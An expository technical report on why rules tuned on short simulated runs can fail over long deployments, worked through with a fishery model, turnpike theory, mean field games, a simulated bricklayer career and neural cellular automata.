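# Training on short simulated runs to control long-term population behaviour

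## Short training runs and long-lived populations

Developers often use simulation to tune the rules that govern a population of cells, vehicles, fish, website users or software agents. They write a rule with adjustable parameters, run it on a simulated population for a few dozen steps, score the run, adjust the parameters and start again. After many rounds, they take the rule with the best score and use it for thousands of steps. This often works, but it sometimes fails because the rule scored well by using up a resource that runs out just after a training run would end, or because conditions arise later that never came up in training.

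A *rollout* is one simulated run, in which each step starts from the state the previous step produced. The *training horizon*, T, is the number of steps that count towards the score in training, and the *deployment horizon* is the number of steps the trained rule runs for in use. A run is a *closed loop* when the outputs of the rule or model determine the states it receives next. For example, a weather model runs in a closed loop if it forecasts a month ahead by starting each day's forecast from the previous one, so an error on day two carries into day three. Starting from fresh measurements every morning would break the loop.

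### Short-run and long-run scores

The *population state* m_t is the size of the population at step t and the distribution of its members over types and conditions (how many are young, how many are sick). *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Carmona and Laurière, 2026) treats this distribution as part of the state of the decision problem. It replaces a very large population with one representative member coupled to the distribution of all the others.

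A rule with parameters θ acts on m_t, the population moves to its next state, partly by chance, and the step earns an expected score r_t(θ). The average score over a training run is

J_T(θ) = [r_1(θ) + r_2(θ) + … + r_T(θ)] / T

and the long-run average J_∞(θ) is the value that J_T(θ) approaches as T grows without limit. When the system settles, J_∞ is also the average score over the *long-run distribution*, which is how often each state occurs after settling (dynamical systems theory calls it the invariant measure). The *attractor* is the set of states that the system approaches and then stays near. It may be a single level, a repeating cycle or something more irregular, and it generally changes with θ. If a rule has several attractors, J_∞ depends on where the run starts, so comparisons need a common starting state. Some rules never settle at all. *Convergence of Actor-Critic Learning for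 Mean Field Games and Mean Field Control* (2025), which scores population control at the limiting distribution, simply excludes them from the candidates.

Let θ_T be the candidate with the highest J_T and θ_∞ the candidate with the highest J_∞. The *mismatch* is the long-run score lost by deploying the first instead of the second:

mismatch = J_∞(θ_∞) − J_∞(θ_T)

It is never negative, and in a few models, such as the fishery in the next section, one can calculate it exactly.

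*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) notes that one policy, or rule, can do better over a short run while another does better eventually. It illustrates slow settling with a process that gives no reward until it jumps, with a small probability per step, to a state that gives high reward forever. We can turn this process into a choice between two rules by adding a steady alternative, using illustrative numbers. Rule A scores 0.3 at every step. Rule B scores 0 until the population recovers and 1 from then on, with a 1 per cent chance of recovery after each step. Over 50 steps A averages 0.30 and B averages 0.21, so training selects A. In the long run B averages 1, so the mismatch is 0.7. Training selects B only if its runs last at least 77 steps.

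### How long is long enough

Adding and subtracting short-run scores splits the mismatch into three differences:

[J_∞(θ_∞) − J_T(θ_∞)] + [J_T(θ_∞) − J_T(θ_T)] + [J_T(θ_T) − J_∞(θ_T)]

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because θ_T has the highest J_T. Neither outer bracket can exceed G, the largest gap between J_T and J_∞ over all candidate rules. So the mismatch is at most 2G.

This is a worst case. If a short run scores every rule too low by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, so the mismatch is zero even though G may be large. The mismatch comes from errors that differ between rules. In the example, a 50-step run gives exactly the right score for A but scores B too low by 0.79.

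The size of G depends on how fast the candidates settle. Suppose that under every rule the expected score at the first step is within C of its long-run value, at the second step within Cρ, at the third within Cρ², and so on, with one ρ below 1 for all of them. These errors sum to at most C/(1−ρ), and averaging over T steps gives

G ≤ C / (T(1−ρ))

We can treat 1/(1−ρ) as a settling time. With scores between 0 and 1, C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the settling time is 10 steps, and a run of T = 1,000 steps keeps the gap below 0.01 and the mismatch below 0.02. With ρ = 0.99 and T = 50, the bound on the gap is 2, which is useless because the scores only range from 0 to 1. Short training is therefore safe when T is much longer than the slowest settling time among the candidates.

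Researchers usually measure settling by the *mixing time*, the number of steps after which the distribution over states is close to the long-run distribution, whatever the starting state. *Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-horizon Average-reward Markov Decision Processes* (2019) includes a corollary that the remaining distance halves with each further mixing time, which makes 1/(1−ρ) roughly 1.4 mixing times when mixing is slow. Kearns and Singh require only that the average score settle, which can take much less time, for instance when members keep moving between conditions that all score the same.

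The assumption is demanding because it requires the same ρ for every rule. In a system with finitely many states, where every state is reachable from every other and the motion is not strictly periodic, the population settles geometrically under each fixed rule. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) explains that a common rate for all rules takes a further argument. One sufficient condition is that every step, whatever the action, has some minimum chance of resetting the system to the same reference distribution. Many populations have no such reset. *Beyond Exponentially Fast Mixing in Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Suttle, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) lists situations in which fast uniform settling fails, including very large state spaces and systems that can stay stuck in one region for a long time.

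Larger problems also tend to settle more slowly. In *Continual Learning In Environments With Polynomial Mixing Times*, Riemer, Raparthy and colleagues (2021) prove that, in a broad class of problems that can grow in size, the mixing time grows at least as fast as some power of the number of states. They extrapolate from their measurements that, on a common benchmark of six Atari games with a switch every 50 million steps, it would take about 15 billion steps to estimate the average score to within 5 per cent. Developers cannot wait that long between updates, so they update early, which causes what Riemer and colleagues call myopic bias.

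One cannot reliably tell from a short run that it was too short. In 61 per cent of 50-step runs, rule B scores zero throughout and appears to have settled.

### Why training runs stay short

The most obvious reason to train on short runs is to save computation, since every adjustment of θ needs fresh rollouts. *DC-Ada* (2026), a method for adapting the sensors of robot teams, compares candidates on truncated runs to stay within a fixed budget. The paper acknowledges that this selection is generally biased relative to the full-length objective. The only general guarantee it gives is that the omitted reward cannot exceed the number of omitted steps times the maximum reward per step, a weak bound if training covers 50 steps out of 1,000.

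Long runs also give a poor learning signal. Many methods compute a gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters, by multiplying one factor per simulated step, and over many steps the product can explode or vanish. To avoid this, Song, Kim and Scaramuzza (2024) cut a 240-step run of a walking robot into ten 24-step segments in *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Using Differentiable Simulation*. They acknowledge that this biases the gradient and may limit which tasks the robot can learn. For methods that learn from sampled outcomes, the problem is noise. In *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), agents trained with a limit of 5 interactions learned quickly, then got worse with further training and often stopped too early when given more steps. Training with a limit of 20 was slower and noisier, but eventually began to produce more robust behaviour.

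Sometimes data covering long periods do not exist. Video models that simulate an interactive world learn from clips of a few seconds, but users then run them for minutes. *LongForcing* (2026) calls this mismatch the supervision-horizon gap. Real outcomes can also be slow, and a patient may relapse or a customer may leave years after the decision that caused it. Where live experiments are too expensive or dangerous, developers train on logged records, but *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) notes that delayed consequences are hard to infer from such logs.

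Longer training runs are not always better. In *Temporal horizons in forecasting*, Vilimelis Aceituno, Miller and colleagues (2025) trained forecasting networks at a range of horizons and found that the best training horizon was longer than a single step but usually different from the test horizon. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) reports that training towards more distant goals can make a policy worse at reaching nearby ones. Short training also sometimes carries over to longer tasks. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that policies exist for which training on nearby goals improves success on distant ones.

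### Four sources of failure

The following division into four is the report's own, and real cases often combine several of them.

**Horizon truncation** occurs when the training objective leaves out some consequences of an action because they arrive too late to be counted. For example, a household that skips roof repairs saves money every month until the roof leaks. In a simple model by Nidadala and Guthi, a greedy action earns 1 per step, a patient one earns 0, and any greedy choice triggers a large penalty just after the scored window closes. With a window of 51 steps and a penalty of 1,000, the greedy rule scores 51 in training but −949 once the penalty is included, while the patient rule scores 0 in both cases. The training score stays the same however large the penalty is.

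**State-distribution shift.** Long runs reach states that never occurred in training, so the rule has had no practice in recovering from them. *LongForcing* analyses this with two probabilities, that of slipping from a good state into a degraded one and that of returning. For example, two rules might both slip with probability 1 per cent per step, while one recovers with probability 20 per cent per step and the other never recovers. If both start in good states, the chance of being in a degraded state after five steps is 3.3 per cent for the first and 4.9 per cent for the second. A noisy evaluation could easily miss this difference, but in the long run the figures are 4.8 and 100 per cent. Short runs from a good state contain few degraded states and so offer little practice in recovery. *Persistent-state training* addresses this by starting new runs from states that earlier runs produced.

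**Simulator error.** A simulator's departures from the real system accumulate, so one that is accurate over a short run can be far off over a long one. Song and colleagues used a simplified model of the robot's body to get smooth gradients, and kept resetting its state to that of a more accurate simulator so that small discrepancies would not build up into unrealistic states. With simulator error, the earlier bound on long-run loss becomes 2(G + S), where S is the largest gap, over all candidates, between the simulated T-step score and the real one. A longer run generally shrinks G, but S may grow because the simulator has more time to drift.

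**Population response.** The population changes its size, make-up or behaviour because of the rule applied to it. If a navigation app sends every driver down a quiet side street, the street becomes busy, which a test on a few drivers would miss. *From Distributional to Temporal Interactions in McKean–Vlasov Games and Control* (2026) compares two ways mathematicians pose such problems. One holds the population distribution fixed while optimising the rule, then requires the two to be consistent. The other lets the distribution change along with the rule. A developer who tunes a rule against a fixed population and applies it to everyone without checking for consistency has left out the population's response.

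### Wrong objectives and changed environments

Two other problems can look like horizon truncation. The first is a badly chosen objective. Suppose a city wants pedestrians to be able to cross, but scores its traffic lights only by the number of cars that pass per hour. A longer run won't add pedestrians to that score. The rules θ_T and θ_∞ can be identical, so that the mismatch is exactly zero, and still be bad. Scoring the candidates over the full horizon distinguishes a bad objective from truncation, because if the winner is still unacceptable, the objective was wrong. The literature uses these terms more loosely. Nidadala and Guthi call their greedy example "objective misspecification", reasoning that truncating the score changes the task. This report classes it as horizon truncation because their full-length score ranks the patient rule first.

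The second is an ordinary change of environment, such as a drought or a new law. A mismatch can arise without any such event. Riemer and colleagues derive their long settling times, and the myopic bias that follows, for environments whose transition probabilities never change. Population response is harder to distinguish from a change of environment, because in both cases the developer sees a population that no longer resembles the one in training. The difference is whether the change would have happened under a different rule. If a drought halves a fish stock whatever the quota, that is a change of environment. If the stock halves because the quota was too high, that is population response, and a long enough rollout in an accurate simulator would have included it.

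## A fishery where the mismatch can be calculated

A lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, which is as many as it can feed. Each period a fleet catches a fixed fraction f of the stock, and the fish left over multiply by a growth factor g, up to the cap of 100. If x_t is the stock at the start of period t, then

catch = f·x_t

x_{t+1} = g(1−f)·x_t, or 100 if that is smaller

Training chooses the fraction f that gives the largest total catch over T periods, starting from a full lake. Deployment then uses that fraction indefinitely. The model is deterministic and the simulator is exact, so any mismatch comes only from truncating the horizon.

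### The best fixed fraction

Suppose the stock doubles each period, so g = 2. Catching half of a 100-tonne stock leaves 50 tonnes, which grow back to 100, so the fleet can land 50 tonnes every period forever. A smaller fraction also keeps the lake full but catches less. A larger fraction shrinks the stock every period until almost nothing is left, so its long-run average catch is zero. The best long-run rule is therefore f = 0.5.

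A one-period training run selects f = 1, because emptying the lake yields 100 tonnes and the sustainable rule yields 50. With two periods, the fleet catches 100f tonnes in the first and 100f × 2(1−f) in the second. The total is 100(3f − 2f²), which peaks at f = 0.75 with 112.5 tonnes, against 100 for the sustainable rule. At f = 0.75 the stock halves every period, and after twelve periods about 0.02 tonnes remain. By the end of the third period, one period after the training run ends, the f = 0.75 rule has caught 131.25 tonnes and the sustainable rule has caught 150. The f = 0.75 rule never reaches 150 tonnes, however long it runs.

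For three periods, the calculation is easier with q = g(1−f), the factor by which the stock changes each period. The total catch is 100(1 + q/2 + q²/2 − q³/2). Its slope is proportional to (1−q)(1+3q), which is positive for 0 ≤ q < 1 and zero at q = 1. The best choice is therefore q = 1, which means f = 0.5.

So the mismatch is 50 tonnes a period, the entire sustainable catch, when T is 1 or 2, and zero when T is 3 or more. The general bound from the previous section, 2G, is too loose to show this drop to zero. However long the training run, some fraction just above 0.5 scores almost 50 tonnes a period in training and nothing in the long run, so G is at least 50 and the bound is at least 100. The bound takes account of these rules, under which the stock collapses slowly, even though none of them has the highest training score when T is 3 or more.

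### Slower growth needs longer runs

For other growth rates the sustainable fraction is 1 − 1/g. Consider raising f slightly above it, by a small amount ε. The fleet gains 100ε tonnes in each of the T periods. But the stock now shrinks by a factor of about gε each period, and these reductions accumulate, so by the end of the run the lost catch adds up to about 100ε(g−1)T(T−1)/2. The gain grows in proportion to T, the loss roughly with its square. Overfishing stops paying when the loss is at least as large as the gain:

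T ≥ 1 + 2/(g−1)

This compares the sustainable fraction only with its neighbours. To rule out a better choice further away, write the total catch for q ≤ 1 as

H(q) = 100(1 − q/g)(1 + q + q² + … + q^(T−1))

Dividing the slope of H by q^(T−1) gives a quantity that falls as q rises, so the slope can change sign only once, from positive to negative. If the slope is still non-negative at q = 1, it is positive at every smaller q, and the sustainable fraction gives the largest H.

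The threshold is 3 periods when the stock doubles each period, 21 at 10 per cent growth, and 101 at 2 per cent. The table shows what training selects at 10 per cent growth, where the sustainable fraction is 0.091.

| Training horizon T | Selected f | Catch over T periods | Catch at f = 0.091 | Stock left after T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 100.0 | 9.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 100.2 | 18.2 | 0.3 |
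| 5 | 0.54 | 105.7 | 45.5 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 122.0 | 90.9 | 14.7 |
| 20 | 0.097 | 182.1 | 181.8 | 86.5 |
| 21 | 0.091 | 190.9 | 190.9 | 100 |

A ten-period run selects a fraction near 0.25 and leaves about 15 per cent of the stock. The row for T = 20 is more worrying because the selected rule looks almost right. It beats the sustainable rule by less than 0.2 per cent and leaves most of the fish at the end of the run, but after 1,000 periods less than 0.1 tonnes would remain.

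Even training on long enough runs selects the largest fraction that the stock can sustain, which leaves no margin for error. If the real stock grows by a factor of 1.9 when the simulator assumes 2, then f = 0.5 shrinks it by 5 per cent a period, and less than 1 tonne is left after 100 periods. If a bad winter cuts the stock to 80 tonnes, fishing at 0.5 keeps it from recovering. Fishing at 0.45 would give up a tenth of the catch and avoid both problems. Longer training in the same simulator would not select this lower fraction, because the simulator has no bad winters and no uncertainty in g.

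### Putting a price on the remaining stock

The one-period rule empties the lake because fish left in the water add nothing to the score. One repair is a *terminal value*, a term added at the end of a short run to stand for everything that would happen afterwards. Suppose each tonne in the lake after the last round of growth adds v to the score. In a one-period run, catching one more tonne adds 1 to the score but removes g tonnes from the final stock, which lowers the score by vg. If v is above 1/g, the best rule never catches more than the lake can replace.

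With g = 2, any v above 0.5 corrects the mismatch, even when training runs last one period. At v = 0.6, for example, catching everything scores 100, catching three quarters scores 105 and catching half scores 110. With 10 per cent growth (g = 1.1), v must exceed 0.91.

Longer runs can make do with a rougher guess. Repeating the slope calculation with the extra term shows that, for runs of two periods or more, training selects the sustainable fraction if

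v ≥ [1 − (g−1)(T−1)/2] / g

At 10 per cent growth, the required price falls to 0.5 for a ten-period run and to zero for a 21-period run. A developer who can simulate only ten periods, and who knows the value of the stock only to within a factor of two, could therefore still get the right rule.

Valuing the remaining stock too highly does no harm here, because the lake cannot hold more than 100 tonnes and fish saved beyond that add nothing to the score. Most fisheries would leave less room for error. If growth slows gradually as the stock rises, a one-period planner leaves the right number of fish only when v is exactly 1, and a higher value leaves too many uncaught. In more complicated problems, developers rarely know the right value in advance, and many methods estimate it from experience as a learned value function, which a later section covers.

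### Discounting later catches

Another option is to count every future catch but give later ones less weight. With a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, the first catch counts in full, the second δ times, the third δ² times and so on. For q ≤ 1 the infinite sum is 100f/(1 − δq), and its slope with respect to q has the same sign as δ − 1/g, whatever q is. The best fixed rule therefore preserves the whole stock if δ exceeds 1/g and catches everything in the first period if δ is below 1/g.

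People often translate a discount factor δ into an effective horizon of 1/(1−δ) steps. At 10 per cent growth, the threshold of 0.91 corresponds to 11 steps, about half the 21 that a run with a hard stop needs. The effective horizon can be shorter with discounting because harvests in the distant future always keep some weight, and those harvests are lost if the fish are gone.

An owner who can earn interest at rate r discounts by δ = 1/(1+r), so the condition means that the stock survives if it grows faster than money in the bank. In the 1970s, the mathematician Colin Clark used richer models to show that even an owner with no competitors may profit most from fishing a stock to extinction. This happens when the owner's discount rate is high enough relative to the stock's maximum reproductive rate, and the last fish still sell for more than they cost to catch.

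The threshold also depends on the length of a simulated step. With yearly steps, a discount factor of 0.99, a common default in reinforcement learning, is high enough to protect a stock that grows 10 per cent per step. If the developer switches to daily steps, the same stock grows by about 0.026 per cent per step and the threshold rises to 0.9997, so a discount factor of 0.99 would lead to an empty lake.

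### Planning two periods ahead, then replanning

The rule so far applies the same fraction in every period. A planner could instead choose a separate fraction for each of the next two periods, apply only the first, check the stock and plan again. Engineers call this receding-horizon planning or model predictive control.

With g = 2 and a full lake, the planner will take everything in the second period, since later catches don't count. In the first period, each extra tonne caught reduces the second-period catch by two tonnes, unless the lake would refill anyway. The best plan is therefore to catch half now and everything next time, for a total of 150 tonnes. After catching half, the planner finds the lake full again and makes the same plan, so it never carries out the second step and the stock lasts for ever. The same reasoning works for any growth factor above 1. At 10 per cent growth, a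 two-period planner is sustainable, whereas a fixed rule needs a 21-period training run to be sustainable.

Replanning fixes the problem only because the plan can use a different fraction in each period. The planner can then put all of its destructive fishing in the last period, which replanning discards. If the planner had to use the same fraction in both periods, it would choose 0.75, carry out the first period, and choose 0.75 again at the next stock level.

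The planner also handles a drop in the stock or an error in the growth factor better than the fixed rule. If the stock drops to 40 tonnes, the planner stops fishing for one period, lets the stock reach 80, then catches 30 and leaves the 50 that refill the lake. If the true growth factor is 1.9 and the planner uses 2, an error that destroyed the stock under the fixed rule, it still leaves 50 tonnes each time. The stock settles at 95 tonnes and the fleet lands 45 tonnes a period, about 5 per cent less than the best possible.

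A planning horizon of two periods is enough because a fish spared today increases the catch available in the next period. If young fish took five periods to reach catchable size, a planner looking two periods ahead would find no benefit in leaving any fish in the water. The horizon must include the first consequences of restraint, but not necessarily all of them.

### The turnpike property

The plan "half now, everything next time" extends to longer runs. Over T periods, the best schedule for the doubling lake is to catch half the fish in every period except the last, and all of them in the last. This yields 50T + 50 tonnes. No schedule can yield more, because the remaining fish can add at most 50 tonnes between catches, which limits the total to the initial 100 tonnes plus 50 for each of the T − 1 intervals. Emptying the lake in the last period, instead of catching half, adds 50 tonnes however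 long the run is.

*Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (Faulwasser and Grüne, 2020) describes the pattern across many problems. Optimal plans with different starting points and lengths all approach the best steady state, stay near it for most of the run, and may leave it towards the end. The economists Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow named this the turnpike property in 1958, after the toll roads that drivers take for the long middle part of a journey even when getting on and off them adds distance.

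In the basic version, the number of steps that an optimal plan spends more than a given distance from the steady state has a limit that does not depend on T. A stronger, exponential version bounds the distance at step t by

C(ρ^t + ρ^(T−t))

with ρ below 1 and neither constant depending on T. The first term is the effect of the starting point, which fades, and the second is the effect of the end, which appears only when the end is near. With C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and T = 100, the bound is about 0.01 halfway through and 0.59 five steps before the end.

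Faulwasser and Grüne illustrate this with a fishery in continuous time, in which the stock grows more slowly as it approaches its natural limit of 5 units. With the prices they use, the best steady state has a stock of 2.75 and a fishing rate of 2.25. They compute optimal plans from starting stocks of 0.5, 2.5 and 4.5. As long as the stock stays above its permitted minimum, each plan uses only three fishing rates: zero, the steady rate and the maximum. The plan starts with no fishing if the stock is low, or with the maximum rate if it is high. The rate then stays at the steady level until near the end, when it switches to the maximum.

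Their explanation of the last switch also explains why a terminal value works. The solution gives the stock a shadow price, which is the amount by which one more unit would improve the rest of the plan. This price is not zero at the steady state, but it has to be zero at the end of a run with no terminal value. The plan leaves the steady state because the two prices differ. A badly chosen terminal value also makes plans leave the steady state. In a second version of the fishery, the objective rewards the square of the final stock, and the optimal plans finish with more fish but a worse running score.

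So a good terminal value is the steady-state shadow price, which one can calculate without simulating a long run. Breiten and Pfeiffer (2018), in *On the Turnpike Property and the Receding-Horizon Method for Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control*, use it in a receding-horizon planner and prove that the planner's departure from the optimum shrinks exponentially as its planning horizon grows. Their proof covers only systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, and it requires a minimum time between replannings.

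The turnpike property also explains why the fixed fraction did so badly. A fixed fraction can't be low for most of the run and high in the last period, so training spreads the final clear-out over the whole run. A rule that takes the number of remaining steps as an input could learn the proper schedule. To deploy that rule indefinitely, the developer would have to keep that input large so that the final phase never begins.

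All of this requires that the steady state be reachable and that no other way of running the system have a better long-run average. If rotating between fishing grounds yields more on average than fishing all of them steadily, the best plans will follow the rotation. The gain from temporarily leaving the steady state must also be limited, as it was when emptying the lake. Trélat and Zuazua (2025), in *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, prove the exponential version for linear systems with quadratic costs, provided the controls can steer the system from any state to any other. For nonlinear systems their general result is local, and they note that some simple examples still cannot be analysed.

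### Many decision-makers at once

In the lake, one manager sets the catch for everybody, but in many populations each member makes its own choices, under conditions that depend on what the others do. *Mean field games* are models of very many such decision-makers, each of whom responds to the distribution of the whole population and has a negligible effect on it. A solution is an equilibrium in which each member does what is best for itself given the distribution, and their combined behaviour reproduces that distribution.

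Cirant and Porretta (2021), in *Long time behaviour and turnpike solutions in mildly non-monotone mean field games*, prove an exponential turnpike estimate for such equilibria. Let m(t) be the density of the population over positions at time t, and let Du(t) be the gradient of the members' value function, which determines which way they move. Bars mark the steady-state versions. Then

‖m(t) − m̄‖ + ‖Du(t) − Dū‖ ≤ M(e^(−ωt) + e^(−ω(T−t)))

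for all times between 1 and T − 1, with M and ω independent of T. Each norm is the largest difference at any position. In a long enough game, then, the population spends most of its time close to one fixed distribution, and its members follow nearly fixed rules.

The proof requires each member's movement to include some random noise of its own. The Hamiltonian, the function that turns the value gradient into movement, must be convex and Lipschitz. The Lipschitz condition in effect limits how fast members can move, though a companion result allows a quadratic Hamiltonian if the crowding term grows slowly enough. Members may have a mild preference for crowded places, but the strongest preference the theorem allows shrinks to zero as the noise does.

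The last condition matters most for long deployments. Noise spreads a population out, while a preference for being near others draws it together. Cirant and Porretta point out that if this preference is too strong relative to the noise, the same game can have several equilibria, including some in which the population cycles forever. A short run might then capture only part of a cycle, which a developer could easily mistake for the settled state.

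When members dislike crowds, there is even a formula for the rate. Carmona and Zeng (2024), in *Leveraging the Turnpike Effect for Mean Field Games Numerics*, obtain it for a game with quadratic movement costs:

ω = ½ · min(2π² · m̄_min, γ)

Here γ is the minimum rate at which a member's cost rises with the local density, and m̄_min is the steady-state density at the emptiest position. For a population spread evenly over an interval of length 1, with γ = 1, the decay rate is 0.5, and the exponential factor falls to 1 per cent after about 9 units of time. A stronger dislike of crowds speeds up settling only up to a point, beyond which the density at the emptiest position limits the rate.

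Carmona and Zeng use these estimates in training. They solve such games with the Deep Galerkin Method, which trains neural networks to satisfy the game's equations but seems to perform much worse as the horizon grows. To correct this, they add a term to the training loss that penalises solutions for straying further from the steady state than the turnpike estimate allows. They report that this version outperforms the original. It requires solving the steady-state problem first, but that is usually easier than solving the game over the full horizon.

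Real populations are finite, and *Turnpike Properties in Linear Quadratic Gaussian N-Player Differential Games* (Cohen and Jian, 2025) proves a similar estimate directly for games with N players, linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Under stronger assumptions, which keep the players' parameters within common limits as N grows, the constants in the estimate do not depend on N.

The turnpike results show that a long game settles, but the equilibrium it settles into can be bad for everyone. If each boat owner chooses a catch separately, for example, the lake may end up overfished. The same problem comes up later with language-model agents that share a fishery.

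### When a longer horizon does not help

In the lake, a longer training run solves the problem because the best f is easy to find. The total catch has a single peak as f varies, so a method that moves f uphill in small steps will reach it from any starting point. The bound of 2G in the previous section assumes that the search finds the rule with the highest training score. If the search stops at a rule that scores ε below the best possible, the bound becomes 2G + ε, and lengthening the run does not necessarily reduce ε.

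Maass and Janzen (2026), in *Completion vs Optimality*, simulate a bricklayer's career from age 16 to 65 in 49 yearly steps. Harder work earns more reward but wears out the knee. The knee's preservation score starts at 1, and wear accelerates once it falls below 0.6. Early damage has no immediate effect on the reward. Dynamic programming works backwards from the last year, comparing effort levels at every combination of age and knee condition. The resulting schedule uses modest effort from the start and ends with a preservation score of 0.794.

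In the main experiment, Maass and Janzen fixed how the worker divides time between tasks and used a policy-gradient method, which estimates its gradient from sampled runs, to learn only how hard to work. They trained ten policies on each of four horizons (13, 20, 30 and 49 years) with an exact simulator, and tested all of them on the full 49 years. At every horizon, six to eight of the ten policies ended up with almost the same schedule, with maximum effort at 16 and a steady decline afterwards. These policies had a final preservation score of 0.523 whether they had trained on 13 years or 49.

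The proposed explanation is that the policy settles on high effort before the long-term costs can influence training. With an undamaged knee, extra effort brings an immediate reward and no immediate penalty. In the 49-year condition, all eight policies that failed in this way had reached maximum starting effort within the first 1 per cent of training. For a simplified model with two effort levels, Maass and Janzen prove that the expected first update favours the higher level whenever the horizon is below a critical length. With the bricklayer's parameters, that length is about 11 years, so the proof covers none of the four horizons in the experiment.

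A test of the explanation gave a mixed result. If the first updates are decisive, policies that start at low effort should avoid the trap. Maass and Janzen set the starting effort to about 0.2, the optimal level according to dynamic programming, and decided in advance that six or more escapes out of ten would confirm the explanation and three or fewer would refute it. Four policies escaped, compared with two before. The other six rose to maximum effort early in training, which suggests that training keeps pushing policies towards high effort well after the first update.

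Longer training runs can also make policies worse, as happened in a related experiment where the policy also chose how to divide its time. In this simulation, a worker is dismissed for spending too little time on the main task, bricklaying. Policies trained under this rule lasted until an average age of 27.8. Others trained on runs that continued past dismissal, with a penalty instead, and lasted only until 24.7 under the real rule. Maass and Janzen attribute this to the form of the penalty, which did not enforce any positive share of time on bricklaying, so training drove that share towards zero.

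The size of the effect is uncertain. A second simulation, of a 20-season basketball career, runs on the same simulation engine and produced the same poor schedule in only four of ten policies at the full horizon. Also, the main measure is the final state of the knee, while training maximised total reward. Maass and Janzen argue that the two rise and fall together, but one policy in the low-effort test scored 0.846, better than the dynamic-programming schedule, presumably because it worked less than was optimal.

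A developer can tell this failure from horizon truncation by using the training runs to score a rule that is known to last. In the doubling lake with T = 2, the sustainable fraction scores 100 and the selected one scores 112.5, so the objective ranks the wrong rule higher, and the developer needs to lengthen the runs or add a terminal value. If the lasting rule scores higher than the selected one, the objective ranks them correctly but the search has failed, and the developer needs to change how the search starts or explores.

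## Cellular automata trained for 96 steps and run for thousands

The fishing rule had one adjustable number, so its long-run behaviour can be worked out in a page of algebra. A neural cellular automaton has about 8,000, and the only practical way to find out what it does after thousands of steps is to run it. It is a grid of cells that all repeatedly apply the same small neural network, each using only its own state and those of its eight neighbours. Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues (2020), in *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, trained such networks to grow a picture, such as a lizard, from a single seed cell, as a toy model of how an embryo develops from one egg.

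### One rule for every cell

Each cell holds 16 numbers. Three give its colour, and a fourth, alpha, is 1 inside the target picture and 0 in the background. Training can use the other twelve for anything, and they work rather like chemical signals between cells.

At each step, fixed filters estimate how fast each of the 16 numbers changes from left to right and from top to bottom around the cell. Together with the cell's own numbers that makes 48 inputs, from which the network computes a change to the cell's state. If x_t is the state of the whole grid at step t, the update is

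y_t = x_t + M_t · f_θ(K∗x_t)

x_{t+1} = g(x_t) · g(y_t) · y_t

K∗x_t stands for the 48 inputs at every cell and f_θ for the network with parameters θ. M_t is a *random update mask*, drawn separately for every cell at every step as 1 or 0 with equal probability, so about half the cells change each time. Mordvintsev and colleagues included it because living tissue has no central clock. The *living mask* g is 1 where the cell or a neighbour has an alpha above 0.1, and 0 elsewhere. It erases everything outside the pattern, so nothing can regrow if the whole grid dies.

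A training run lasts T steps, with T usually drawn at random from a range such as 64 to 96. The loss compares the four visible numbers in each cell with the target picture:

L(θ) = average of (x_T − target)² over all cells and visible numbers

Training then backpropagates the loss through all T steps and adjusts θ. The loss does not measure the twelve hidden numbers or anything that happens after step T.

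### Three choices of starting state

In the simplest recipe, *grow*, every training run starts from the seed. When Mordvintsev and colleagues ran these models for longer than in training, some patterns died out, some kept growing and some were almost stable. Short training in the fishery rewarded emptying the lake, but here it neither rewards nor penalises the collapse.

One remedy is to train on much longer runs and apply the loss several times along the way. Memory limits this approach, because computing the gradient requires storing the intermediate results of every step. Spitznagel and Keuper (2026), in *A New Kind of Network?*, measured memory use during training on small images. An automaton with 19,000 parameters, run for only 32 steps, needed 2.8 gigabytes, compared with 0.2 gigabytes for a conventional image network with 2.8 million parameters.

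The second recipe, *persist*, is the simplest form of persistent-state training. It keeps the runs short but lets later runs start from the final states of earlier ones. It uses a *sample pool* of 1,024 grid states, initially all seeds. Each round of training draws a small batch from the pool and replaces the highest-loss state in the batch with a fresh seed, so that the rule can still grow the pattern from one. It then runs the batch for the usual number of steps, adjusts θ, and puts the final states back in the pool.

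*Regenerate* adds damage by erasing a random circular patch from some of the states in the batch before each run. The original version used batches of eight, replacing one state with a seed and damaging the three with the lowest loss.

### The same test at step 96, different results at step 4,096

The original article showed the differences between the recipes mostly through animations of single models. *Where Does Randomness Matter in Neural Cellular Automata?* (Zuo, Shi and Liu, 2026) compared the recipes by training 30 models, ten with each, on two target images, a flower and a heart. All 30 had the same architecture, learning rate and number of training rounds, and trained on runs of 64 to 96 steps. Every model passed the same test at step 96, an error (the loss above) below 0.02, and was then run to step 4,096.

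| Recipe | Image | Median error, step 96 | Median error, step 4,096 | Kept the target | Mean repair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow | Flower | 0.000066 | 0.26 | 1 of 5 | −46% |
| Grow | Heart | 0.000019 | 0.34 | 1 of 5 | −46% |
| Persist | Flower | 0.00011 | 0.00065 | 5 of 5 | −7% |
| Persist | Heart | 0.000061 | 0.000085 | 5 of 5 | +4% |
| Regenerate | Flower | 0.00043 | 0.00070 | 5 of 5 | +85% |
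| Regenerate | Heart | 0.00057 | 0.0013 | 5 of 5 | +99% |

Eight of the ten grow models lost the target, and all 20 of the other models kept it. The grow models had the lowest median error at step 96 on both images, so a developer who chose a recipe by its short-run score would have picked the only recipe whose models lost the target. A grow model of the heart had the lowest error of all 30 models at step 96, at 0.000005, but its error had risen to 0.36 by the end of the run.

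None of the eight failed patterns died out. The four failed flower models had errors between 0.24 and 0.39, well above the roughly 0.06 that a blank grid would have. Overgrowth is the likely reason, since it was one of the failures in the original experiments.

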